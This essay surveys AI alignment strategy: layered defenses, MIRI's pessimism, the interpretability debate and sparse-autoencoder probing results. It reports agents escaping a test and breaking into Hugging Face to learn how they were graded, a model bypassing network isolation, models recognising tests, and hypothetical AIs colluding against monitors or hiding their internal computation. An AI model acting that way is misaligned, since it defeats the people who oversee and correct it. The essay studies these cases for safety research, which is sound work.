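Other developers also describe their protections as layers. Dung and Mai point out that Google DeepMind's 2025 plan explicitly cites defense in depth when discussing misuse, and that OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls it a core principle of the company's whole approach. These statements are evidence of what companies think they should do, but the events of 2026 showed that practice could fall well short.

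In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet during a test. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test graded them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discussed the attack that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They use "alignment" for changes to the model itself and "control" for measures outside it. They judged that the AI community had endorsed defense in depth (layering several protections) in principle but had given alignment by far the most attention and investment. They argue that already known control measures would have prevented the attack and that OpenAI had not used them.

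Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that extra money would probably do more good in control than in alignment. Many security professionals blamed simple negligence, but they think control also needs new research to keep up with more capable agents. Neither alignment nor control would stop a person who deliberately uses AI to cause harm, so they also want defenses against particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, so they propose making companies liable for what their agents do and setting standards for how companies run themselves.

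That admission exposes a gap in the usual calculation of how much protection multiple layers provide, which assumes that every layer is in place. A protection that exists only in research papers doesn't prevent any harm, even if its failures would be independent of those of the other layers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published later, in November 2026, presents the attack as proof that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach. Kapoor and Narayanan stress measures that OpenAI could have taken outside the model, while OpenAI stresses its dependence on one such measure. Both diagnoses fit the layered view, since both describe a system with too little protection behind its main defense.

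OpenAI's training guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), propose requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on their most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of ability can bring behavior that nobody predicted.

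The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) describes three groups of safeguards in the guidelines:

- **Alignment training:** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating and should track whether it recognizes tests. Automated graders should not see its written reasoning, so that it does not learn to disguise that reasoning.
- **Containment:** Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, using partly trained versions of their newest models, and close the gaps they find.
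- **Monitoring:** A live system should flag harmful actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Storage that nobody can overwrite should preserve a record of what the agents did.

The November post also covers later stages and lists four layers: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. After release, a model needs wider access to be useful, so alignment and safeguards around the finished product become more important.

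OpenAI had already needed several of its protections by then. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November post, on September 20 a model in training exploited a configuration error to get around its network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It now has a control system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. People stepped in after one layer failed, but the incident doesn't show how the other layers would have performed against a model that was trying to stay hidden.

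### What layers cost

The most obvious objection is expense. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the July attack added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and reported significant costs and delays to its research. Dung and Mai call such costs and delays a "safety tax" and warn that a high one tempts developers to proceed unsafely.

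Supporters can reply that a single powerful technique may also be expensive. ARC rejected one approach to its vault problem partly because it might need too much computation. Developers can save money by relying on different layers at different stages, as OpenAI does. But a developer with a competitor close behind would still be tempted to skip a layer. Bowman acknowledges that his plan might be enormously slow and expensive, and that it works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time.

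Adding independent checks makes it harder for a dangerous model to pass, but it can also produce more false alarms. If any one of six independent checks can stop a release, and each wrongly rejects 5% of safe models, together they reject about 26% of safe models. Once people have seen many false alarms, they may stop taking alarms seriously. Hendrycks and colleagues called this alarm fatigue and said that a useful detector must catch most hazards and rarely raise false alarms.

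OpenAI checks its models in stages. Simple classifiers examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which study the model's actions and reasoning in more detail. Help Net Security reports that if an alert suggests a serious breach, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Checking in stages reduces the number of alarms that reach people, but each stage may also dismiss a real one. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful acts and the second correctly confirms 90% of those, the two together catch about 86%. Developers therefore need to know whether an additional check can catch harmful acts that existing checks miss or can only dismiss the alarms they raise.

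A long list of layers can also make people overconfident. Chris Leong, commenting on OscarD's essay on the limits of defense in depth, compared weak layers to six children lined up in front of a tank. OscarD adds that many layers are harder to think about as a whole, and that interactions among them give attackers more to exploit. Developers can address these problems by attacking the combined system, as Bowman recommends and as OpenAI says it now does continuously with teams of its strongest models. Simplifying the surrounding systems also helps. After the July attack, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced permissions that were always on. None of these measures protects against a weakness that all the layers share.

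Some techniques don't fit together. Dung and Mai think feedback training and interpretability methods are easy to combine with the way companies now build models. Debate, however, assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas today's models learn most of their abilities first. Dung and Mai also suggest that researchers keep some methods in reserve. For example, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers would want another training method ready.

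The objection most relevant to alignment research is that spreading effort leaves too little for whatever matters most. OscarD suggests that, early in the Covid pandemic, money might have been better spent on testing and approving vaccines faster than on some of the many measures that slowed infection. He replies that different layers of defense employ people with different skills, and that even a weak layer can delay an attacker or warn the defenders. A computer security specialist may have little to offer a project in pure theory, so a field that concentrated on theory would lose much of what that person could contribute.

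His harder worry is that aligning a superintelligence may seem so difficult that most researchers avoid it and build smaller, less important defenses. People must eventually solve the main problem themselves unless weaker AI systems can solve it for them, which he thinks is probably the main reasonable plan. Bowman's bumpers are meant to make those weaker systems trustworthy enough for the job. If the systems can't do the work, or people can't tell whether they have done it, the partial defenses will have given researchers more time but no solution.

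## The case that neither will do for superintelligence

Some researchers expect neither approach to work for superintelligence. They think partial defenses work today because current systems are too weak to get around them or aren't trying to. Once AI is capable enough, they expect most of these defenses to fail at about the same time, so adding more would only delay failure. They also doubt that one main technique would be enough, because it would be developed on weaker AI and would have to keep working through the same change.

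Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of the argument in a 2022 essay. He is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began working on alignment long before today's chatbots. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later revision of the essay, lists reasons to expect that AI development on its current path will kill everyone.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would accept an AI that could do something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible in principle. He thinks that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he doubts that they can find the right methods in time, and on the first attempt that matters.

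Developers can learn from the failures of weak AI, but Yudkowsky expects a misaligned system above some level of capability to kill everyone, which would leave nobody to correct the mistake. Developers therefore have to train and test at a safe level and then rely on the result at a dangerous level, where they have never tested it. He argues that they can't stop at the safe level because several less careful groups will be able to build something stronger within a couple of years.

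To illustrate with invented figures, suppose six independent checks each miss 10% of harmful acts. All six will miss the same act one time in a million. Now suppose a more capable system gets past each check 90% of the time. All six then fail together 53% of the time, even though their failures are still independent. Adding four more checks of the same quality lowers this to 35%, and returning to one in a million would take 132 checks in total. Each added layer therefore helps much less when the layers are poor than when they are fairly good.

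The example assumes that every check gets worse at once, which needs defending. Yudkowsky defends it by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, and for most of human history people's desires served that end well enough. Then technology, including contraception, arrived very quickly in evolutionary terms, and many of the conditions that had tied desire to reproduction broke down together. He expects a rapid gain in AI capability to have a similar effect on whatever keeps an AI aligned. He admits that this is a single case, but considers it the only one in which an optimizing process has produced a general intelligence.

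Yudkowsky also expects many problems to stay hidden until late. One example is a system that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. If researchers know nothing else about the order in which superintelligence's alignment problems will appear, they might guess that this one falls in the middle, with about half appearing after it. Researchers can provoke some of these problems early in the laboratory, as Anthropic did when it planted a flaw for its teams to find. Yudkowsky thinks that helps only if they foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the real problems.

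Several of the layers that laboratories now use are AI systems that check other AI systems. Yudkowsky expects these to fail too, because two sufficiently advanced systems with different goals could do better by cooperating against people than by policing each other. For example, a system that designs dangerous machinery might commit to sharing the gains with the system that inspects the design. He limits this example to AIs that can verify each other's commitments, and says that human-level intelligences cannot. The argument is therefore a reason not to rely on AI monitors later, but it doesn't count against today's monitors.

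He thinks better insight into models would not be enough. If researchers could see that a moderately capable AI was planning to kill people, they still wouldn't know how to build a much more capable one that had no such plan. Their laboratory might refuse to run the dangerous system, but a competitor might build its own two years later.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, called the same worry the "sharp left turn" in 2022. He means a point at which an AI's abilities begin to carry over to many new fields but its alignment carries over less well. Soares imagines conversations with supporters of several plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, and asks how each plan would handle the turn. He warns that he may be misrepresenting them.

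One plan is to train AI to be truthful, so people can ask it whether it is plotting against them. Soares replies that nobody knows how to make a very capable system keep pursuing any chosen goal, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible. Truth is harder to define than diamond, so a plan that starts with a truthful AI assumes the main problem is already solved.

Soares has two objections to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The first is that an AI may gain abilities other than through training, as people gained most of their technology through culture rather than genes. Developers who then found bad intentions might have no quick way to train them out. The second is that the AI may develop concepts that the reporter cannot translate. Soares compares this to a scientist whose instruments can decode what animals see but are little help with a species that has begun to do abstract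 mathematics. If the reporter improves along with the AI, it goes through the sharp left turn too, and people need some way to keep it honest.

A defender of the ELK work answered that these objections seemed to amount to a claim that the problem might be unsolvable, and that the discussion was too vague to help. The complaint about vagueness is fair, especially for the first objection, because Soares gives no way to tell how much capability would come from outside training or how quickly. ARC's plan might work if the amount is modest.

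He is more encouraging about interpretability and wants people to put more effort into it. But he thinks it would solve the hard problem only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the turn, the AI were of a kind that people can aim at a goal, and the tools showed people how to aim it. He is skeptical of all three conditions and expects interpretability to make some other plan work better.

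Soares also considers an obvious objection to the evolutionary analogy. No one was guiding evolution to make humans care about leaving descendants, whereas AI developers can look for bad motives and train against them, and a little cleverness might be enough. He accepts that clever ideas could work, but he says the ones he has examined would predictably fail, and he asks for specific proposals. The objection still weakens the analogy, because human evolution, the one known case, differs from AI training in a way that could matter.

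In *A central AI alignment problem*, also from 2022, Soares says a big reason for his pessimism is that almost nobody works on the technical problems he considers most central, such as how to aim a powerful AI at anything at all. He denies thinking that alignment is extraordinarily hard. This concern is about how researchers divide their effort, and more of them could address it by changing what they work on.

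### More basic science, or a halt

Some people who accept much of this argument want foundational research into what intelligence is, how goals form inside a mind, and how to recognize a concept in a system that thinks differently from people. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has set out a program of this kind in a series of posts. Soares describes its central idea as the suspicion that concepts have a common format, which depends more on the structure of the world than on the mind that uses them. If so, people who understood the format could find a concept such as "diamond" inside an unfamiliar AI and perhaps aim the AI at it.

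Soares doubts that Wentworth's idea is right, but it is the only proposal in his survey that he praises for attacking the central problem, because it would still help after an AI's way of thinking had changed. He was disappointed that Wentworth had by then turned mostly to describing human values.

Since 2024, MIRI has put policy and public communication ahead of its own technical research, and it calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In their 2025 book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Even sympathetic readers have disagreed about whether this claim covers plans that laboratories could follow but don't intend to.

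Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that if the leading developers all held back, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely across the world. MIRI's later position doesn't contradict this, but it depends on governments agreeing to something much more demanding than a pause by a few companies. One alignment researcher has argued that people dismiss such agreements too quickly, since large political changes have often seemed impossible until shortly before they happened. That is a reason to be uncertain about whether a halt will happen, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

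### The quarrel over "marginalist" research

These disagreements became public in December 2025, when Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It explained why the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would now pick problems with a clear use for safety. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected in a comment. He thought choosing research by its expected impact within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, because nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before they existed.

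He wrote that many safety researchers of his generation had a "marginalist mindset" and worked on projects, such as tests of dangerous abilities, frightening demonstrations and policy proposals, that could not solve misalignment even if they succeeded. He said it looked as if everyone had given up, and he feared that newcomers would do so without ever learning what an attempt at a fundamental solution was like. Ngo is similarly frustrated in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, where he says he thinks the alignment community keeps failing to achieve its goals and often adopts strategies that backfire.

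Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AI safety and alignment, wished Ngo would acknowledge that many people believe marginal work can greatly reduce the risk. Shah thinks nearly all progress happens that way. He said methods such as chain-of-thought monitoring and AI control could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know beforehand that they would succeed. Another respondent, apparently Nanda, agreed that gradual improvements could reduce the risk a lot, but did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, and thought a search for a new paradigm might reduce the risk further or waste a lot of time.

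Ngo conceded that "marginalist" was a poor word because it combined two kinds of work he distrusted. One is useful mainly for persuading politicians and company leaders. The other, which he called engineering, tries to make models safer without understanding them more deeply. He wanted more science, which he would recognize partly by its potential to explain something fundamental about intelligence and partly by whether people could know in advance that a solution would work. Shah replied that Ngo's "engineering" covered much of what most people call science, including a great deal of academic research.

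The exchange also showed that Ngo's position is milder than MIRI's. He put the chance of catastrophe below 50% and denied that everyone will die without a deep theory of intelligence. He claimed that work has to be principled to be reliably beneficial, and that engineering reduces risk only if people get lucky. The two areas he felt sure about were mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems).

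Shah found this combination of views odd, and explained why using a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. If the chance of success follows this curve, small improvements matter most when the odds are about even. On the standard curve, one unit of progress raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, but raises a 0.7% chance only to 1.8%. Someone who thinks the odds are about even should therefore expect ordinary engineering to help a good deal, while someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky has reason to look for something much bigger. Shah's argument doesn't apply to Ngo if he thinks people can't tell which projects are improvements, and Ngo did say he was confused about whether much safety work was good or bad.

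One commenter challenged the scientific alternative by pointing out that open-ended curiosity had also driven the AI research that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers did try to understand thinking, and that the rise of deep learning could be seen as the field setting that aim aside to improve measurable performance. He admitted that such an explanation is easy to fit to events afterwards. He offered no way in the thread to estimate how soon a science of intelligence would produce something usable, which leaves a gap in his case.

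### Using early AI to align later AI

People who favor partial defenses need them to hold only against the first systems that can do useful alignment research, not against superintelligence. Those systems can then help find better methods. Bowman's bumpers are meant for this stage, and OpenAI's Superalignment team had a similar plan.

Nanda accepts much of the pessimism. In his 2025 response to Amodei, he doubted that any method would be a highly reliable safeguard against superintelligence, by which he roughly meant a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He saw three remaining options: decide not to create superintelligence, rely on automated researchers that are not yet superintelligent to find better methods, or deploy superintelligence without fully reliable safeguards after doing what we can to improve the odds.

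He still favored a portfolio because it has value under the second and third options. Imperfect checks can make the automated researchers safer to use and reduce the danger if somebody takes the gamble anyway. He added that systems short of superintelligence could be very dangerous themselves, which would justify the work even if none of it carried over to superintelligence. Nanda and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about whether there will be a useful period before superintelligence arrives than about whether today's techniques would hold against it.

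During that period, the AI must be able to do research that people can't do quickly enough themselves, but still be too weak to defeat their checks. Yudkowsky argues that no AI is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His argument concerns one decisive act, such as disabling the world's AI chips, so it doesn't directly rule out an AI that only makes human researchers faster. Ngo's contribution to a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, starts from the observation that AI had solved several "grand challenges" with much less general intelligence than people had expected to need. If alignment research is like chess in this respect, the useful period could be long. But research on a system nobody has built lacks the clear rules and undisputed winner of a chess game.

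People must also be able to use results from an AI they don't fully trust. They can do this for some kinds of work, by checking a proof or running a program on current models. But they can't test whether a method will still work on a superintelligence until one exists, and that is the result they most need. A deceptive AI could deliberately give them a method with a subtle flaw, and an honest one could do so by accident. Anthropic's 2026 work on automated research did not test this part of the plan, because it covered only failures that benchmarks already measure.

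The risk grows if each generation of AI helps to align the next. Suppose each handover has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, the handovers are independent, and nobody catches the errors. After ten handovers, the last system has about a 60% chance of being aligned. Good checks between generations would raise that figure, so the bootstrapping plan still needs working layers of defense at every step.

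*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* points out another difficulty: an AI good enough to help a company's safety team could also help everyone else there build more powerful AI. The author expects such a tool to speed up the dangerous work more, since an aligned system is probably harder to build than an unaligned one. The tool could still do more good than harm, the author grants, depending on which parts of alignment prove difficult. A laboratory can change the balance by reserving computing power for safety, if it keeps that commitment better than OpenAI reportedly did.

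The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also bears on the plan. Layers that could hold for early systems may fail for reasons as ordinary as neglect, which Kapoor and Narayanan blamed in that case. But people found out, stopped the work and strengthened the defenses. Yudkowsky thinks that kind of recovery will become impossible later.

### What could change their minds

Yudkowsky's view is hard to test because he expects many of the worst problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous. He would predict good behavior in weaker systems whether or not later ones will be safe.

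Both sides can cite a case that Google DeepMind describes. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on a model called Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognizing tests. When researchers weakened the pattern in its internal activity that they associated with this recognition, misaligned behavior reappeared at about 8%. Tests that were informative on earlier models had failed on a more capable one, much as Yudkowsky would expect. But people could still study the system, and a second method exposed part of what the first had missed. If recognizing tests is an early form of the deception he placed in the middle of his list, then by his own rough estimate about half of the problems are still to come.

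Soares is clearer about what he would count as a solution. He would consider a method for keeping a very capable AI aimed at any chosen goal, even making diamond, an enormous advance. He also offered to exchange lists of training methods with his critics and to change his mind if one surprised him. These offers concern ways of getting through the sharp left turn, and he doesn't say what observation would persuade him that the turn isn't coming.

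The claim that all alignment methods would fail at once becomes harder to defend if AI gains ability mainly through training, in steps small enough to study, and alignment methods fail one at a time across several large increases in capability. Yudkowsky could answer that all of those increases took place below the dangerous level. His opponents face a similar problem, because no number of successes on weaker systems proves that a method will work on a much stronger one.

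Researchers could test one of his conditions sooner. Before training a more capable model, they could write down which new failures they expect, then compare the list with what they find. A long run of accurate forecasts would make it more believable that they can anticipate the failures of the first dangerous system.

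## Whether one technique can be reliable enough: the change of mind among interpretability researchers

Interpretability offers the best evidence on whether one technique can become reliable enough to justify most of the effort in alignment research, because its researchers have tested it and some have changed their minds. Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of its founders, for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Nanda told him he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

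Most people in this dispute agree that interpretability has some use, but they disagree about whether a clean result from its tools could ever justify trusting a model that may be trying to deceive its examiners.

### Early hopes and early critics

Nanda once published a list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risk from AI. One was auditing models for deception, which he thought researchers might manage without understanding a whole model, perhaps by picking random parts and working out what each did. Another was finding general laws of how models work, which would let researchers predict more about models nobody had built yet.

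Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, rejected most of the list. He had taught interpretability and thought he had steered too many students toward it. His general complaint was that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He expected that if Google DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a model, ordinary prompting would have contributed more to the discovery than interpretability.

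Segerie's case on deception drew on Hubinger's tech tree, in which only the top two of eight levels offer any means of dealing with deceptive models. He judged that the field had reached level two and had already met negative results at level four. He also rejected the plan of listing every feature in a model (roughly, every concept it represents internally) and checking the list for dangerous ones. If one component responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognizing a dangerous gun. The abilities that matter most, such as hacking, come from many features working together, each of which may look harmless.

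An inspector may also correctly find no plan for betrayal in a model because none exists at the time. Segerie quoted Hubinger's own warning that a model could behave well because pleasing an overseer is a good general way to gain influence. Such a model would not need a plan to betray anyone later, just as a robot that cleans factories has no plan for what to do in a jungle.

Segerie also worried about the division of effort. At one AI safety training program in June 2023, 14 of 16 final projects were on interpretability. One of the program's organizers answered that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills, so they are poor evidence of where researchers end up.

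Hubinger replied to Segerie that he thought the other ways of dealing with deception were even harder. Ngo answered that breakthroughs are unpredictable, an argument he later used against "marginalist" research. A Google DeepMind researcher described the company's interpretability work as mainly a bet on creating new tools that other alignment techniques could build on, which is a more modest aim than detecting deception.

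In a later review of his own post, Segerie called some of its claims incorrect and said he had become more hopeful, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. He still thought the post was right about the community's priorities.

Dan Hendrycks, an early advocate of the layered view, has criticized interpretability for years. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers should not expect to explain a large model by following every neuron, just as meteorologists don't predict a storm by following every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can grasp an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, the model would not have needed to be so large. Any short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

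Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods with disappointing results. In one 2020 test, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random numbers. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did one task. The components they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

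Their argument is strong against hoping for a complete explanation of a model, but weaker against searching for one particular thing, since a doctor can find a tumor without explaining the whole body. They accept this, and prefer "top-down" methods that look for a trait such as honesty in patterns across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop those methods, so he is recommending his own approach over a rival one.

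### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Sparse autoencoders were the tool behind much of the later optimism, including Segerie's. At a given layer, a model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder rewrites that list as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction the autoencoder has learned, and each f is a number for how strongly that direction is active. Training rewards a close match and penalizes the use of many directions at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one text. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a direction and try to name it. The number of directions can be very large, such as 131,000 in one Google DeepMind experiment. Whatever the sum fails to reproduce is left as unnamed error.

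Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the directions against. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, reported a test that avoided this problem. They reasoned that autoencoders, if they were a real advance, should help with some task that people care about regardless of interpretability. They chose detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's openly available models.

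They expected autoencoders to do better here. An ordinary probe uses all the numbers in x, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful directions should have to rely on the concept itself, so it should work better when the requests change.

The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples, checked them on another 1,014, and then tested them on 3,850 of an unfamiliar kind. Some harmful requests were wrapped in jailbreaks, and the final test used different jailbreaks from the training set. The team also made harmless requests that looked harmful. For example, a training prompt might ask the model to count the words in a dangerous text, while a prompt in the final test might ask it to repeat the text in capital letters.

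The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, so the ordinary probe put about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order on unfamiliar requests. A probe that used a single autoencoder direction couldn't fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 directions fitted them and did well on familiar requests, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted.

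Smith and colleagues then checked whether the autoencoder was losing information by training an ordinary probe on its reconstruction of x instead of x itself. The probe's score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, which would mean about one more pair in twenty in the wrong order. Some of the information that distinguishes harmful intent had evidently ended up in the reconstruction error. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

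Autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the autoencoder directions that best separated harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team cleaned the data, which also improved the ordinary probe, so the comparison slightly understates what autoencoders contributed. However, the team thought simpler methods might have found the same flaw.

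This result came from one task, which is not enough to judge whether autoencoders are useful, and the team did not know what caused it. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly, in which case better ones might succeed. But results from other groups pointed the same way. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda also co-authored, compared autoencoder probes with ordinary ones on many datasets and found that simple methods did just as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, members of that study's team say they were "initially tricked" by promising results, which disappeared each time they worked hard to find a strong simple method for comparison.

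There are exceptions. Researchers at Anthropic found autoencoders slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse. A later study found them better at spotting personal information, though not when all the text was in English.

One critic thought the test had been misread. The critic said the team had tested whether a classifier works better when it depends on a few understandable concepts, and that there was never a strong reason to expect this. On this view, the negative result shows a limit of interpretability in general on this kind of task and is only weak evidence against autoencoders in particular. That would be better news for autoencoders but worse news for interpretability as a safety method, because safety monitoring consists largely of such tasks.

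Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on autoencoders and guessed that the field had invested too much in them, though they kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behavior. They were also impressed by ordinary probes, which take little enough compute to run all the time. But the jailbreaks were written to fool the model rather than the probe, so the probe's score of 0.999 gives little idea of how it would do against a model that was trying to hide something.

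### A model with a planted goal

In Anthropic's auditing game, also from March 2025, teams searched a model for a planted flaw. The flaw was a hidden goal, so the game came much closer to the problem of deception. Sparse autoencoders could help with this, unlike with harmful requests. The difference makes sense because the auditors did not know what to look for, and a probe needs labeled examples of what it is meant to detect, while an autoencoder can find a concept that nobody thought to ask about.

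Besides knowing that there was a goal to find, the auditors had one important advantage. Researchers had planted the goal by training the model on documents, which made up a small fraction of a dataset the auditors received. Google DeepMind's interpretability team admired the work but noted that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search of this dataset for suspicious text. If a model picked up a bad aim through ordinary training, there might be no such documents to find, so the team was very unsure the approach would work on a real case.

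The game is therefore good evidence that auditors can sometimes find a hidden goal. It would be much better evidence of reliability if some of the models had contained no hidden goal, or if auditors had audited many models and counted their misses.

### Nanda's reasons for doubt

In May 2025 Nanda explained why he no longer expected interpretability to provide a highly reliable safeguard. Writing for himself and not for Google DeepMind, he began with the argument that had once convinced him. A clever deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its own thoughts would be much harder, so only looking inside it can settle whether it is aligned. Nanda thought this argument was rigorous in judging black-box methods but neglected to apply the same rigor to interpretability.

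His first reason is that the tools are prone to error. Models store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons, which is called superposition. Researchers can therefore miss concepts, misread the ones they find, or explain only a fraction of what a model does. These problems arise even when a model is not hiding anything.

Researchers also have trouble telling whether they are improving, because no one knows what is going on inside a model and they must rely on stand-in measures. A 2026 study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, shows that these can mislead, because an autoencoder can reproduce much of its data with the wrong features. The study used artificial data whose true features were known in advance. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

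Another difficulty is what Nanda calls the long tail. Models seem to have some clean, understandable structure along with many messy rules of thumb, special cases and half-learned habits. He guessed that important abilities, including deception, would be in the clean part, but he could not be sure.

Even with much better tools, researchers would have to check the whole model to rule out deception, as Hubinger had pointed out. Nanda asked whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of it. If a small model contains a billion concepts, as Amodei thought possible, researchers who understood 99.99% of them would still have 100,000 left to examine.

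An example with invented figures shows why a positive finding is much stronger evidence than a clean result. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive, and a tool flags 60% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If the tool flags the model, the chance of deception rises to 75%. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 10%. For a clean result to lower the chance to one in a thousand, the tool would have to flag about 99.6% of deceptive models. Nanda was accordingly more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out.

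He gave two more reasons. First, most of the best results came from toy models or older language models. He thought researchers could extend the methods to larger models, but probably only with a lot of help from AI, which would add errors. Second, a smart enough AI might learn to arrange its internal computation so that the tools could not read it. Hiding its computation this way may be harder than faking an answer, but nobody has shown that it is impossible.

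Nanda's rough standard, a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, is hard to verify, though he said his argument did not depend on the exact definition. To be 95% confident that a technique met it, testers would need to see the technique stop about 3,000 independent attempts at catastrophe without a miss, and the attempts would have to come from systems as capable as the one they were worried about.

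He had the same doubts about black-box methods. He thought it generally implausible that people could be very confident about any complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. He also admitted that it is risky to forecast what a science will never achieve, and said he was "not that confident." He thought a new way of building models might make them easier to understand. Large numbers of AI researchers might also find breakthroughs, or simply inspect every component in detail, and he did not feel able to reason about what they could do.

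One commenter suggested a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a new system from the part they understood and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. Nanda replied that explanations that seem complete can still contain things nobody has understood, for instance in the exact strengths of the components. Another commenter said 99.9% was far off because, as far as he knew, the best explanations accounted for roughly 20–50% of the tiny parts of models that they tried to explain. Nanda's main worry was that nobody would manage it.

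His reasons are not equally strong. His point that the tools miss things applies to those of 2025, and better tools could weaken it. Proving a negative is a problem for any search that is not exhaustive, however good the tools get, and it matters most when people want to rely on one technique alone. If interpretability is one check among several, researchers can use what it finds without treating a failure to find a problem as proof that none exists. Nanda proposed this role, in which probes that need little compute could monitor a model constantly and trigger more demanding tests when something looked wrong.

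### The pivot to pragmatic work

By December 2025 Nanda's whole team had changed direction. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. According to Google DeepMind's account of the change, the team had improved the autoencoders on technical measures, such as how closely they reproduced a model's activity with a given number of directions, without knowing how much a better score mattered. It felt that it had learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders could make models understandable. Errors also persisted as the autoencoders got larger, and larger ones kept finding new concepts in what smaller ones had left as error.

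Instead of relying on these measures, the team starts with a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from acting differently when they are being tested. Researchers then choose a "proxy task," something they can measure on current models that should show progress toward the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and build something more complicated only if those fail. Researchers who explore out of curiosity set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, then look for a measurable result and usually move on if they can't find one.

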